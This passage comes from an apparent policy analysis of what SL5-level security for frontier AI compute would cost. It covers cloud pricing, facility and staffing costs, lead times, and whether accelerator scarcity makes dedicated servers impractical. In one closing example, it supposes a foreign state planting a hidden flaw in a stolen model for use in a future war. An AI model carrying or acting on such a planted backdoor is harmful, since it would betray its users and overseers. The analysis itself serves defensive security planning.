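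Amazon and Microsoft do not appear to publish accelerator prices for their Secret government cloud regions, so the premium over their commercial regions is unknown.

### Buildings, staff and lead time

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would need "tens of billions in funding". The estimate does not separate the cost of security from the cost of the chips, power and buildings that any frontier data centre needs. Security could be only a small part of the figure, since Anthropic is paying $45 billion to rent part of its capacity from one supplier for six years, but it could also be most of it. The draft SL5 standard describes the shielded rooms and racks in detail, but a developer would have to ask builders what they cost.

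Extra staff would probably be cheap by comparison. In the previous section's cluster of 100,000 accelerators, technicians replace about 33 a day. If each replacement takes an hour and the rules require a second person, the extra work adds up to about seven full-time jobs. The harder problems are finding people who can pass the checks and waiting for the results.

Slower research could cost more than either, but nobody has measured it. Interactive coding is banned inside weight enclaves, and confidential computing also removes some of the tools engineers use to make models faster, such as detailed timing and profiling of GPU programs. Engineers can do that work on unprotected machines with a harmless model, but the large differences between tuned and untuned software suggest that the results may not carry over.

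The protections in Thiergart and colleagues' draft take years to prepare, so a company that wants the option of SL5 in 2028 or 2029 has to start paying now, before it knows whether its models will need it. Waiting is also expensive, because at the Nscale price a developer goes without $625 million worth of computing for each month that a 460-megawatt site stands unfinished. Nevo argues that preparing the tools early does not in itself slow AI development, because nobody has to use them until they are needed. This is true of research and designs, but less so of a building, which has to follow one design or the other.

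### Does scarcity make dedication unaffordable?

When accelerators are scarce, an idle one costs a developer more than its rent, because it could have served customers the developer is turning away. The developer may also be unable to buy 42% more hardware at any price. Anthropic's rush for capacity, including a contract with a week-old company, suggests that developers do face this shortage. On this argument, a rule against sharing would reduce research and slow service, and developers would look for ways around it.

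The argument that dedicated hardware wastes scarce computing power is weak for training, because large runs rarely share servers anyway and a ban on sharing would change little. It is stronger for serving, but it assumes that only outsiders can use the machines during quiet hours. A company short of computing power has plenty of its own work waiting. Renting to outsiders makes sense only if they will pay more than that work is worth, which is unlikely during a shortage.

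The greater risk from scarcity is that a developer in a hurry signs with more suppliers, some of them new. Nanos and colleagues point out that each supplier brings subcontractors that somebody has to check. Exclusive servers do not reduce this risk, because it comes from the companies that operate them. Some of these companies, such as Google and SpaceX, also develop competing models.

The objection is strongest for smaller companies. A developer with one modest but dangerous model and few users cannot fill a server and has no other work to run on it. Its cheapest option is to rent a single GPU in a machine shared with other customers, but such a developer is also the least likely to have staff who can check how well the operator isolates customers from one another.

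A company that can afford dedicated hardware may still decide against it. Nevo argues that a company that spends heavily on security when its competitors don't will fall behind them, and that developers bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft. For instance, if a foreign state planted a hidden flaw in a model for use in a future war, the developer's profits would not suffer in peacetime. For the largest developers, the price of dedicated servers is therefore probably a smaller obstacle than the lack of a rule requiring their competitors to pay for them too.
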